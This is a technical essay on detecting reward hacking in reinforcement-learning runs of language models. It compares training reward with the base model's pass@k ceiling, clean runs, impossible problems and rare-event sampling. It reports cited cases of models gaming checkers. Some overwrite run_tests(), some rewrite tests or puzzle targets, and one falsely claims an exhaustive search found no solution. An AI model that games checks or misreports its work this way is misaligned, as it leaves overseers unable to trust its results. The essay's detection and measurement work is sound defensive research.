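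An even more lenient checker can leave the pass@k check with nothing to measure. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could calculate exactly which features of a request determined each decision and score every explanation against them. In one set-up, the training checker scored only whether the model gave the right decision, not its reasons. The reward reached 100% almost at once. In 137 of 150 steps, all rollouts earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those steps. The model could evidently make the right decisions from the start, which put the base model's pass@k at or near 100% and left no room for a hack to exceed it.

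### A loophole that the model discovers

In the test-overwriting environment, which Deng and colleagues also use, the prompt mentions a function called run_tests() and the model can write its own version. The environment's developers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They had removed the problems that the base model solved in all 16 attempts. The base model solved the remaining problems about 20% of the time, and it hacked, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its responses.

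The model learned the hack after 80 to 100 steps. On separate evaluation problems, about 79% of the trained model's responses were hacks, meaning they passed only the tests the model had written for itself. Another 14% solved the problem but also defined run_tests(). A model trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked in about 0% of its responses.

The run found the hack easily, even at a rate of 0.09%. With 256 rollouts per step, a hack or an attempt turns up about once every four steps, and the chance of at least one in the first ten steps is about 90%. Each problem gets only about 52 rollouts in the whole run. If the model had learned each problem independently, about 95% of them would never have produced a hack to reinforce. The trained model nevertheless hacked on most problems, including ones it had not trained on, because it had learned a strategy that works on all of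 them. Such a strategy can spread quickly because the model uses the same parameters for every problem.

The check has a good chance of catching this run. At least 93% of the trained model's responses would earn the reward: the 79% that hack and the 14% that both solve the problem and overwrite the tests. The check flags the run only if the base model's pass@k is lower than that. The developers do not report it, but in Yue and colleagues' experiment the base model solved 67.2% of the competition problems in 256 attempts. If Qwen3-4B solved a similar share of these LeetCode problems without hacking, the trained model's pass rate would be well above the base model's pass@k, though the base model's rare hacks would also count as successes and narrow the gap.

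Models do not always find an available loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker scores the same responses for comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many variations of the set-up. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In the example run, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Much of that gap came from weak tests that passed honest but buggy code, as on MBPP. The averaged check would probably not have flagged such a run, which would have been mostly correct because nearly all of the rise in reward was genuine.

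### How much a rare hack raises the ceiling

Suppose that Qwen3-4B attempts the hack at the same 0.09% rate on every problem and that every attempted hack succeeds. On a problem that the base model never solves honestly, its pass@k is then 1 − 0.9991^k, all from hacking, which is the figure in the table's second column. The third column instead assumes that all the hacks occur on 5% of the problems, at a rate of 1.8% each, and averages over all problems. The last column assumes the even rate again and gives the share of problems on which the base model would have to find no honest solution in k attempts for a training reward of 93% to be above the ceiling. All of these figures are calculated from the 0.09% rate, not measured.

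| k | Hacks alone, spread evenly | Hacks alone, on 5% of problems | Honest failures needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 7.1% |
| 256 | 20.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,024 | 60.2% | 5.0% | 17.6% |
| 4,096 | 97.5% | 5.0% | no share is enough |

With evenly spread hacks, a larger k weakens the check because the base model both hacks more problems and solves more honestly, which raises the ceiling. Beyond about 3,000 attempts, the hacks alone put the ceiling above 93%, so the averaged check could not flag this run even if the base model solved no problems honestly.

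With k = 256 and an honest pass@256 of 67.2%, as in Yue and colleagues' experiment, the ceiling would be about 74%. If the model kept solving 20% of problems whenever it didn't hack, the hack would have to spread to about two thirds of the rollouts before the reward reached that ceiling. This is above Deng and colleagues' 50% threshold for the onset of hacking, so the alarm would come after onset, though perhaps not long after if the hack spreads quickly.

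The figures in the second column are upper limits for two reasons. First, they are calculated with hacks spread evenly across problems, which is the worst case for the check. Pass@k rises steeply and then flattens as the success rate increases, so a fixed number of hacks raises the average most when every problem has an equal share. Second, the 0.09% includes failed attempts, which the training checker rejects, so they don't raise the ceiling.

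Deng and colleagues have the data to settle this. They sampled the base model 1,024 times on each of the 992 problems and estimated the rates of hacking and of correct solutions for each problem. In some runs they sorted the training problems by hacking rate. This would make little sense if every problem had the same 0.09% rate, because each would then show about one hack in 1,024 samples on average, and the order would be mostly noise. They plan to publish the step-by-step rollouts and rewards of 305 runs in this environment, which, together with the base-model samples, would be enough to run the check on all of them.

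The final reward also matters. Gupta and Joshi list another study in which the model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its evaluator. It ended with a hacking rate of 99.9% and honestly solved 1.2% of the problems. A reward that high is easier to flag when hacks inflate the pass@k ceiling. Even at k = 1,024, with the base rate and even spread assumed above, the check would flag the run if more than about 0.25% of the problems had no honest solution among the base model's samples.

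### Hacks that come from fine-tuning data

A base model that has learned to hack before reinforcement learning raises the ceiling much more. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers into a target, using each number once. The prompt contains two Python files. One has the numbers, the target and an empty line for the expression, and the other has the test. The model returns edited versions of both. The training checker runs the returned test on the returned problem file, so the model can earn the reward by changing either file. A second program, not used in training, tests the expression against the original numbers and target. A response that passes the training checker but fails the second program is a hack.

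Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After three failed attempts, it wrote an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to match. The puzzle has a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10. In the final evaluation, about 60% of this model's responses were hacks, and all of those hacks changed the target.

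They then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They had kept only solutions that passed the training checker, and about 1.2% of these were hacks, mostly from cases where o4-mini could not find an answer. The models' hacking rate was close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but those that learned to hack did so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at hacking rates of 80% to 90%, while the share of real solutions fell. The hack had also changed, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now almost always rewrote the test to accept everything and hardly ever modified the target.

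The ceiling for these runs has to come from the fine-tuned models, since they are the models from which reinforcement learning started. Khalifa and colleagues do not report pass@k for them. If a fine-tuned model hacks as often as its data does, however, the hacks alone give the following pass@k:

| Share of hacks in the fine-tuning data | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 18% | 54% | 95% |
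| 5% | 56% | 96% | above 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 20% | 97% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

In the final evaluation of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a sampling temperature of 1, 85% of responses were hacks. At k = 256, hacks alone would put its pass@k ceiling at about 95%, and honest solutions would raise it further. The check would therefore probably miss one of the clearest recorded cases of reward hacking unless k were small. The fine-tuned model may hack less often than its data, but a hacking rate of about 0.7% would be enough for hacks alone to produce a pass@256 of 85%, and that rate would be hard to distinguish from zero on a plot.

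The lower rows of the table come from a second experiment, in which Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The models started hacking sooner when the share of hacks was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% data, but hacked in roughly half of its responses with the 10% and 20% data. The fine-tuning data that makes a model most likely to hack therefore also gives the check its highest ceiling, which makes the check least likely to detect the hacking.

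A small rate of hacking before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that the rate will grow. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same data, which contained 1.2% hacks, but its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. By the same calculation, its ceiling would be as inflated as the Qwen models'.

### When the hack takes over

The ceiling depends on the base model, the problems, the checker and k, not on how the training run is set up, so any two runs that start from the same model on the same problems have the same ceiling. But the runs can turn out differently. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B with 33 combinations of settings, varying the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem, among other things. Changing any of these moved the step at which hacks became the majority, even when the starting model was the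 same.

More rollouts per problem made the takeover happen earlier, probably because rare hacks then turn up sooner. Starting with the easiest problems also made it happen earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for the end, when hacks have few correct solutions to compete with. If so, the earliest signs of a takeover would appear on problems with a low honest ceiling, where the per-problem form of the check is most sensitive and the averaged form gains least.

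Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack, and anything else for each problem. At each simulated step it draws rollouts from these probabilities and then adjusts the probabilities, including those of problems outside the current batch, using effects it has learned from the records of real runs. Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model and then used it to predict the median onset of hacking in eight new set-ups of the 4B model. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. The large error from real runs shows how much the onset varies between runs that differ only by chance.

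For one of the eight set-ups, with a learning rate less than half the usual one, both estimates had an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset when a run never reaches onset, so hacks probably never became the majority in those runs. The same model with the same ceiling can thus produce both runs that hack and runs that, by this measure, do not.

To take hold in training, a hack must be possible and also have an advantage over the alternatives. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately made the checker for simple arithmetic problems accept wrong answers containing a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the trained model's real accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only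 half the time did no harm, because its advantage was too small. Across these experiments, the damage tracked the advantage multiplied by how often the model used the trigger before training.

This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that the initial hacking rate doesn't determine the onset, but frequency is only one of the two factors in the product, and they also varied the training settings. Where frequency does matter, a higher frequency weakens the check, because a trigger that is already common in the base model's outputs also tends to raise the ceiling.

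The two kinds of loophole can also occur together. In Deng and colleagues' other environment, code earns full reward if it passes the examples shown in the prompt. Among base-model responses that passed only these examples, ordinary buggy programs were fairly common and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs came to dominate training. The common mistakes raise the ceiling, as on MBPP, and a rarer hack can then become more common without exceeding it.

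### The reward of a run without the loophole

A more direct standard is the reward that the same training reaches when the loophole is closed. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) train one model on a clean version of the task, then another on a version with a loophole. They count the second as a hacking model once its reward exceeds the first's. Each model's reward comes from the checker used in its own training run.

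They used four loopholes. On mathematics problems, they either put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number, or had the checker accept any negative number. On coding problems, they either included a solution in the prompt or had the checker accept any program containing the keyword "else". In one example from the negative-number runs, the model works out a counting problem, gets 115,200, and answers −115,200.

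The keyword loophole shows why a clean run can be a better standard than the base model's pass@k. Many ordinary programs contain "else". If half of the base model's responses did, its pass@16 would be above 99.99%, and no reward could meaningfully exceed it. The clean run would accurately show how many problems the model can learn to solve, so the trained model's inflated reward would be obvious.

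On MBPP, the runs with the extra tests serve as the clean reference. Their reward was 8.37 points lower, a difference that the pass@16 ceiling could not reveal because it was 33 points above the reward. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning with the loophole still open. The model hardly hacked and honestly solved about 78% of the problems. At least 85% of the original model's responses passed the training checker, so its reward may have been only 7 points higher, even though it was one of the worst cases of hacking. Comparison with a clean run can reveal a hack with such a small gap only if rewards vary little from one run to the next.

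Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar pattern using exact scores. One of their flawed checkers rewarded an explanation if the features it cited were sufficient to determine the decision. It didn't penalize extra features, so the models learned to add them, in one case citing eight where three would do. The flawed reward ended at 0.940, while the exact score on the same explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871. The flawed reward was only about 0.07 above the clean runs' reward, even though the explanations had become worse. The base model's best of 16 responses probably scored close to the maximum under the flawed checker, since an explanation that cites every feature always passes, so comparing the trained model's reward with that ceiling would not have revealed the hacking.

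A higher reward than the clean run's does not always mean that training taught the model to hack. The model trained on the original MBPP tests would count as a hacking model by Wang and colleagues' definition, but it was making the same mistakes as before training, and a lenient checker accepted them. Comparing the two checkers at the start of training as well helps to identify such cases. The share of accepted rollouts that were false positives hardly changed during training on MBPP, while hacking in the test-overwriting environment grew from almost nothing to most responses. An increase over the course of training is the better sign that the model has learned a hack.

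The main drawback is that a clean run requires someone to know about the loophole and close it, and anyone who can do that would normally just train on the clean version. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rely on having a separate non-hacking model in practice. A clean run may still be worth doing when the better checker takes too much compute to use for the full run. For example, there are about 34 times as many extra MBPP tests as original ones, and a short reference run on a sample of the problems would take much less compute than using the extra tests throughout. Even then, errors in the better checker make the clean run's reward too low and the suspected hacking too large, as happened with the faulty capital-letters problem.

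### Problems with no honest solution

If a problem has no solution that the checker should accept, every accepted response is a hack, and the honest ceiling is zero no matter how capable the model is or how long it trains. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced in 2025, applies this to coding by giving problems incorrect unit tests. According to Khalifa and colleagues, any pass rate above zero on it is direct evidence of hacking, and frontier models cheated on up to 76% of the tasks in its more realistic versions.

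Impossible problems avoid both weaknesses of the pass@k ceiling. Real progress in mathematics or programming cannot raise the score on them, so honest training causes no false alarms. They also leave no room under the ceiling, so a hack becomes visible while it is still rare. Suppose ten of the problems in the test-overwriting environment were impossible and each had 16 rollouts. If the model hacked in 2% of its responses, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 160 rollouts was accepted. At the base rate of 0.09%, that chance would be 13%. The averaged check on the ordinary problems might not detect the hack until two thirds of the rollouts were hacks.

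Impossible problems can also replace the assumption behind the 0.09% calculation with a measurement. Any pass on an impossible problem is a hack, so sampling the base model many times on a set of them would show how much hacking raises the pass@k ceiling at each k, and whether the hack rate is the same on every problem.

Training on impossible problems would be risky. Only hacks can earn reward on them, and GRPO gives an especially large weight to the only accepted rollout in a group, so training would reinforce hacking as soon as it appeared. The model can still attempt these problems during training if their results are left out of the update. EleutherAI similarly suggests placing easily hacked "canary" problems in an evaluation set and watching whether the model begins to exploit them.

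Impossible problems reveal only some kinds of hack. They work well for detecting general tricks that pass regardless of the problem, such as a self-written run_tests(), and code that copies the expected outputs from visible tests. They would not have revealed the MBPP leak, where the accepted programs were genuine attempts that happened to pass three weak tests, because a genuine attempt will normally fail tests that contradict the problem's description.

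A response to an impossible problem is also not always clearly a hack. If the tests contradict the description, a model might treat the tests as what the user wants and write a program to pass them in good faith. The prompt therefore has to state whether the tests or the description takes precedence. The problem also has to be truly impossible, which is easier to ensure in some domains than others. In the Countdown game, a program can try every expression for four numbers and keep only the puzzles with no answer. A model's claim that a problem is impossible is weak evidence. After the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got the same puzzle with the target 57, claimed that an exhaustive search had found no valid solution, and rewrote the test.

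## Running the check on a training run

The four-step outline of the check leaves several decisions open, and a wrong choice can set off a false alarm or hide a hack. No published protocol seems to cover them all. A workable version combines practices that several groups adopted for other purposes, and runs as follows:

1. Copy the prompt, temperature, top-p setting and token limit from the training configuration, and use them for the base model.
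2. Draw n responses from the base model to every training problem, or to a random 1,000 if there are many more, and save them. The number n must be at least as large as k.
3. Run the training checker on every response, and the strict checker on every response that the training checker accepts.
4. Compute pass@k for each problem under each checker. The average under the training checker is the ceiling for the alarm. The average under the strict checker shows how much of that ceiling comes from real solutions.
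5. Before training starts, choose k and the margin by which the reward has to exceed the ceiling.
6. During training, compare the acceptance rate on each batch with the average ceiling of the problems in that batch, and average the difference over about ten steps.
7. At regular intervals, run the strict checker on a random sample of accepted rollouts.

Mismatched evaluation settings can change a score by more than a modest reward hack would. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) evaluated published models in one common set-up. Open-RS3, a small mathematics model, scored 30.9% on the 2024 AIME in that set-up, while its developers reported 46.7%. Tu and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in sampling budgets, prompt templates, dataset versions and scoring rules. Random seeds and decoding settings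 alone can change an AIME score by 3 to 5 points.

Reusing an evaluation script can easily leave the check with different sampling settings from the training run. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used a temperature of 1.0 for training and 0.8 for held-out evaluation, so a ceiling measured with the evaluation settings would not have applied to the training rollouts. The token limit also needs to match, because truncation lowers the ceiling.

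The strict checker should include the training checker's tests. On 313 of the 378 MBPP problems, the original and extra tests share no tests, so a program can pass the extra tests and fail the original ones. If a strict pass requires passing both sets, the strict ceiling cannot exceed the training ceiling.

The gap between the two ceilings also shows where wrong answers are likely to earn reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* ranked problems by the share of accepted base-model programs that failed the extra tests, and this order correlated strongly with the order by false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80). That result concerns ordinary mistakes, and 16 samples per problem would usually miss a hack that the base model hardly ever produces.

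Step 6 requires an acceptance rate, which a training log may not show directly. Deng and colleagues award 0.5 points if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes. If the logged average reward is 1.9 and 90% of programs compile, the acceptance rate is (1.9 − 0.45)/3, or 48%. Dividing 1.9 by the maximum reward of 3.5 would incorrectly give 54%.

Each batch contains only 16 problems. A batch with several easy problems can score ten points above the average for the whole set by luck, so the comparison uses the ceilings of the same 16 problems. Ten steps contain 2,560 rollouts, which reduces the random error in the acceptance rate to about one point. Averaging over a full pass through the 992 problems would take 62 steps, which is slow in an environment where a model learned the hack after 80 to 100 steps.

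### Choosing k

A small k makes honest training look suspicious, and a large k raises the ceiling by counting the base model's rare hacks as solutions. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 problems. The base model solves each of 300 problems in 30% of attempts and each of another 300 in 2% of attempts. It never solves the other 400, but 0.1% of its attempts at each one pass the checker with a hack.

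A run without reward hacking that multiplies the odds of a real solution by 50 ends with a reward of 44%. A run with hacking has a reward of 64% when 60% of its rollouts use the hack, if the model still solves problems at its original rate in the rest. The hacking run ends with a reward of 93%.

| k | Ceiling | Honest run (44%) | Hack in 60% of rollouts (64%) | Finished hack (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
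| 4 | 25% | false alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 16 | 39% | false alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 64 | 54% | silence | alarm | alarm |
| 256 | 69% | silence | missed | alarm |
| 1,024 | 86% | silence | missed | alarm |
| 4,096 | 99% | silence | missed | missed |

Only k = 64 gives the right verdict in every column. In general, k should be at least as large as the factor by which honest training might multiply the odds of success, because honest training that stays within that factor cannot exceed the ceiling. It should also be small enough that the base model's hacks add little to the ceiling. A hack with base rate r raises the ceiling of an otherwise unsolved problem to 1 − (1 − r)^k, which stays below 10% if k is less than about 1/(10r).

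For the 0.09% hacking rate in the test-overwriting environment, the upper limit on k is about 110. With a multiplier of 50, any k between 50 and 110 would work. If a model hacks in 1.2% of its responses, the same rate as in the Countdown-Code fine-tuning data, the upper limit is 8, so no k satisfies both conditions and the check is unsuitable for that loophole.

The right k isn't known exactly before training, so it helps to compute pass@k for every k up to n, which takes no extra samples. One can then track the smallest k at which the base model's pass@k exceeds the current reward. This k is roughly how many base-model attempts one attempt by the trained model is worth. If it jumps from 10 to 200 within a few steps, the run is worth inspecting even if the official k raises no alarm. The official k should still stay fixed, because anyone who wants a run to continue can usually find a larger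 k that silences the alarm.

Given enough attempts, a model can produce behaviour that is rare in any single attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request.

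### Judging a single problem

The per-problem form of the check depends mostly on problems that the base model never solved in n attempts. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. For n = 256, the limit is 1.2%.

Small samples can mislead. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports three problems, one for each model family, where every accepted base-model program passed the extra tests, yet more than half of the rewarded rollouts in training were false positives. Each problem had only one to four accepted base-model programs. Even with four, the base model's true false-positive share could have been as high as 60%.

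If the base model solves a problem with probability 0.005, its true pass@256 is 72%, but 28% of the time all 256 samples fail and the estimate is zero. In those cases, honest training that multiplies the odds of success by 50 raises the reward to 20% and triggers a false alarm. With 100 such problems in the training set, about 28 would trigger one.

A factor of 50 is high, but smaller gains can also push a success rate above its estimated ceiling. Chen Yang looked at 27 competition problems that a base model had solved exactly once in 128 attempts. The trained models DeepScaleR and ProRL failed all 128 attempts on 59% and 44% of these problems, respectively. On the problems they still solved, the success rate rose by a median factor of seven. A sevenfold gain would raise the success rate on the 0.005 problem to 0.035, which is still above an estimated ceiling of zero.

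A tolerance for sampling error follows from the same formula. The highest ceiling consistent with n failures is 1 − 0.05^(k/n), so it depends only on the ratio of n to k:

| Samples per problem | Highest plausible ceiling after no successes |
|---|---|
| n = k | 95% |
| n = 2k | 78% |
| n = 4k | 53% |
| n = 16k | 17% |
| n = 64k | 5% |

If the base model solves a problem in none of 256 samples and k = 256, the trained model clearly exceeds the ceiling only when nearly all of its responses are accepted. Lowering k to 16 reduces the limit to 17%, but then honest training can exceed the true ceiling. A problem with a base pass rate of 0.005 has a true pass@16 of only 7.7%, so honest training that raises the pass rate to 20% exceeds it.

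It is better to use the first 256 samples only to find suspicious problems, and then sample the base model more on those. Drawing 4,096 new samples for each of 50 suspicious problems takes about 205,000 responses. The base model's success rate should be estimated from the new samples alone. Problems get onto the list partly because the base model was unlucky on them, so the old samples make its success rate look too low.

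### What the sampling costs

Computing the ceiling for 1,000 problems at k = 256 takes 256,000 responses. That is more than four times the average of about 59,000 rollouts per run across Deng and colleagues' 325 runs, and 40 times the 6,400 in one MBPP run. A larger run with DeepSeek's batch of 512 rollouts would produce 512,000 rollouts in 1,000 steps, twice the number needed for the ceiling.

Each 4B run by Deng and colleagues took about 49 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or roughly one GPU-hour per 1,000 rollouts. At that rate, measuring the ceiling would take about 250 GPU-hours, though the true figure should be lower because sampling the base model involves no training updates. Even so, for a single short run with a known loophole, repeating the run with the loophole closed probably takes less compute than measuring the ceiling.

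The ceiling is worth computing when many runs share a base model, a problem set and a checker. Deng and colleagues made 110 runs with the 4B model in the test-overwriting environment, and one ceiling would have been enough for all the runs that used the same sampling settings.

Sampling in two stages also saves compute. Chen Yang ran the 4,096-sample stage on only the 700 hardest of 3,000 problems, because every model had at least nine successes on each of the others in the first 256 samples, which puts their pass@4,096 at practically 100%. This took about 3.6 million responses per model instead of 12.3 million. If even the first stage takes too much compute, using fewer problems is better than reducing n below k.

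### How much an alarm should change one's mind

Most alarms could be false even if the check works fairly well, because it depends on how common hacking runs are. No study has measured the rates involved, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that 10% of runs hack, and that the check flags half of the hacking runs and a fifth of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 runs:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
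|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking runs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest runs | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All runs | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 50 of the 230 alarms come from hacking runs, so an alarm raises the probability of hacking from 10% to 22%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to 6.5%. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of hacking by the flagging rate for hacking runs divided by the rate for honest runs, here 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For a flagged run to have a 50% chance of hacking, this ratio would have to be 9. A check that catches half of the hacking runs would then have to flag fewer than 6% of honest ones.

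The starting probability matters as much as the check. If half of the runs with a known checker weakness involve hacking, the same alarm raises the probability of hacking to 71%. A team that keeps records of its past runs can replace the invented rates with its own counts if it also investigates some of the runs that raised no alarm.

### Which problems improved

The pattern of improvement across problems might make an alarm more informative. A trick that gets past the checker regardless of the problem, such as a self-written run_tests(), should raise the acceptance rate on many unsolved problems at once. Honest gains should start with problems that the base model nearly solves. If honest training multiplies the odds of success by 50, a 5% success rate rises to 72%, but a rate of 1 in 2,000 rises to only 2.4%. Nobody seems to have tested this reasoning on a set of alarms.

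There is some evidence that hacks spread this way. The simulator by Deng and colleagues also estimates how much reinforcing a hack on one problem makes hacks more likely on others. In the setup with visible example tests, the problems with the strongest effect included one where the model's code returned its input unchanged for nearly every case.

Other models and environments may not show the pattern. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. In its fine-tuning experiments, hacking generalized much more readily in GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI. EleutherAI's problems also allow different exploits, whereas in the test-overwriting environment the same exploit works on every problem. If each problem needs its own exploit, hacks would appear one problem at a time, much like real progress.

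Honest strategies can also produce the suspicious pattern, as the Manufactoria puzzles showed. A model that learns to finish before the token limit also improves on many problems at once. Problem difficulty may still help distinguish honest gains from hacking. In the circuit-simplification experiment, the honest gains shrank steadily as the circuits got harder, but gains from a hack that ignores the problem should not shrink with difficulty.

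Suppose, again with invented rates, that the pattern appears in 60% of the alarms from hacking runs and 20% of those from honest runs. Of the 230 alarms, 30 from hacking runs and 36 from honest runs would show it, so seeing the pattern would raise the probability of hacking from 22% to 45%. That is enough to justify investigating quickly, but not throwing away the run.

### After an alarm

The first step is to compare the share of responses that each model fails to finish. If the base model is cut off much more often, the ceiling is probably too low, and sampling the base model again with a longer limit will show by how much. The next step is to read a random sample of accepted responses. Hacks usually have to be common to push the average reward above the ceiling. If 43% of accepted responses were hacks, a random sample of ten would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one.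 By the zero-success rule, if none of 60 sampled responses is a hack, the true share is probably below 5%.

It is better to judge the answer itself, because a model's stated reasoning often gives no sign of a hack. EleutherAI searched the reasoning in successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". Early in training, 35 of 56 exploits contained no such words. Later, when exploits were more common, about 17% of 192 contained none. EleutherAI says the early exploits look accidental, as if ordinary reasoning happened to produce exploitative code.

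Clear rules help separate hacks from ordinary failures. In the environment with visible example tests, Deng and colleagues count a program as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and fails every other test. A program that passes some of the hidden tests counts as an ordinary failure. In the test-overwriting environment, they run the model's own run_tests() on a placeholder solution that always returns 0. If the placeholder passes, the tests don't check correctness, and the response counts as a hack even if its solution is correct.

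The next step is to run the strict checker on a larger sample of rollouts from before and after the alarm. If the strict pass rate has risen about as much as the reward, the gain is real and the base model's ceiling was too low. If only the reward has risen, the new reward comes from responses that only the training checker accepts.

Some of those responses may still be correct, so a person should check a few. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* initially classed 69% of the MBPP false positives it reviewed as truly wrong, but lowered that to a final 48% as it found more faults in the extra tests.

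Reading the responses usually reveals the loophole, which makes a loophole-free run possible. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent hacking, uses such a run as its baseline. A successful method should hack no more often than that baseline and perform at least as well. The repaired checker can also regrade the base-model responses saved in step 2, which gives a new ceiling without any new sampling.

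One run of each kind is rarely enough to detect a small difference. Even with five runs per checker, the MBPP experiment could not reliably detect gaps of about 0.2 to 1.5 points in held-out performance. A large hack should be visible with fewer runs.

### Estimating a rare exploit's base rate

Choosing k requires a rough estimate of how often the base model hacks, and direct sampling is slow when hacks are rare. If 1 in 10,000 responses is a hack, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none. Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing responses from a second model, called the proposal, which hacks much more often. Each hack is then weighted by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the proposal.

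Suppose the base model hacks once in 10,000 responses and the proposal hacks in half of its responses, with the same mix of hacks. Every hack is then 5,000 times as probable under the proposal, so its weight is 1/5,000. The estimate is the average over all of the proposal's responses, 0.5 × 1/5,000, which is the correct 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues build the proposal distribution by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. They obtain the vector by comparing activations on harmful and harmless examples. Their estimates of how often a model answers harmfully matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method needs examples of the behaviour and a judge that recognises it, so it cannot measure a hack that nobody has thought of.

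Newer methods don't need examples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the proposal by changing the base model's weights, guided by a score that rises as a response gets closer to the event. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. The paper tested events such as the presence of particular tokens, on models with only 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

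*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, without a proposal. It repeatedly shifts the sampling budget to unfinished responses when the model's internal activations suggest they are likely to end in the rare event.

The main danger is that a proposal misses the most common route to the event. Suppose the base model hacks deliberately once in a million responses and by accident once in 10,000. A proposal that produces almost only deliberate hacks will usually give an estimate of about one in a million, which is about 100 times too low. Occasionally it will produce an accidental hack with a very large weight, and the estimate will jump. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that finding one failure is different from estimating its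 probability.

Long responses make the weights even less stable. If each token of a 1,536-token program were 1% more probable under the base model than under the proposal, the program's weight would be 1.01^1,536, or about 4.3 million. To limit this, Angell and colleagues can switch from the proposal to the base model after the first part of a response, so that the remaining tokens don't affect the weight.

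EleutherAI tested importance sampling on coding exploits. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on solutions that exploit flawed checkers, and then measured how often the model used other kinds of exploit at several points in training. To encourage exploits, the researchers started each response with a few words of reasoning from a second copy, fine-tuned on exploits without any reasoning. They compared the estimates with direct sampling:

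| Training checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The estimates were far too low until exploits were common enough for direct sampling to find them easily. Every response in the importance sample began with reasoning that pointed towards an exploit, but most of the early exploits contained no such reasoning. The estimate at checkpoint 76 was 140%, which is impossible for a probability but can occur when a few responses with large weights dominate the average.

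An error this large would completely change a prediction about a training run. Over 51,200 rollouts, the estimate at checkpoint 1 implies almost no chance of an exploit, while the directly sampled rate implies about 15 exploits. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The rise over the first two or three checkpoints correctly separated all six kinds of exploit that later became common from ten cases where exploits stayed rare. This was an easy test, since eight of the ten cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, and none of the models had gone through reinforcement learning.

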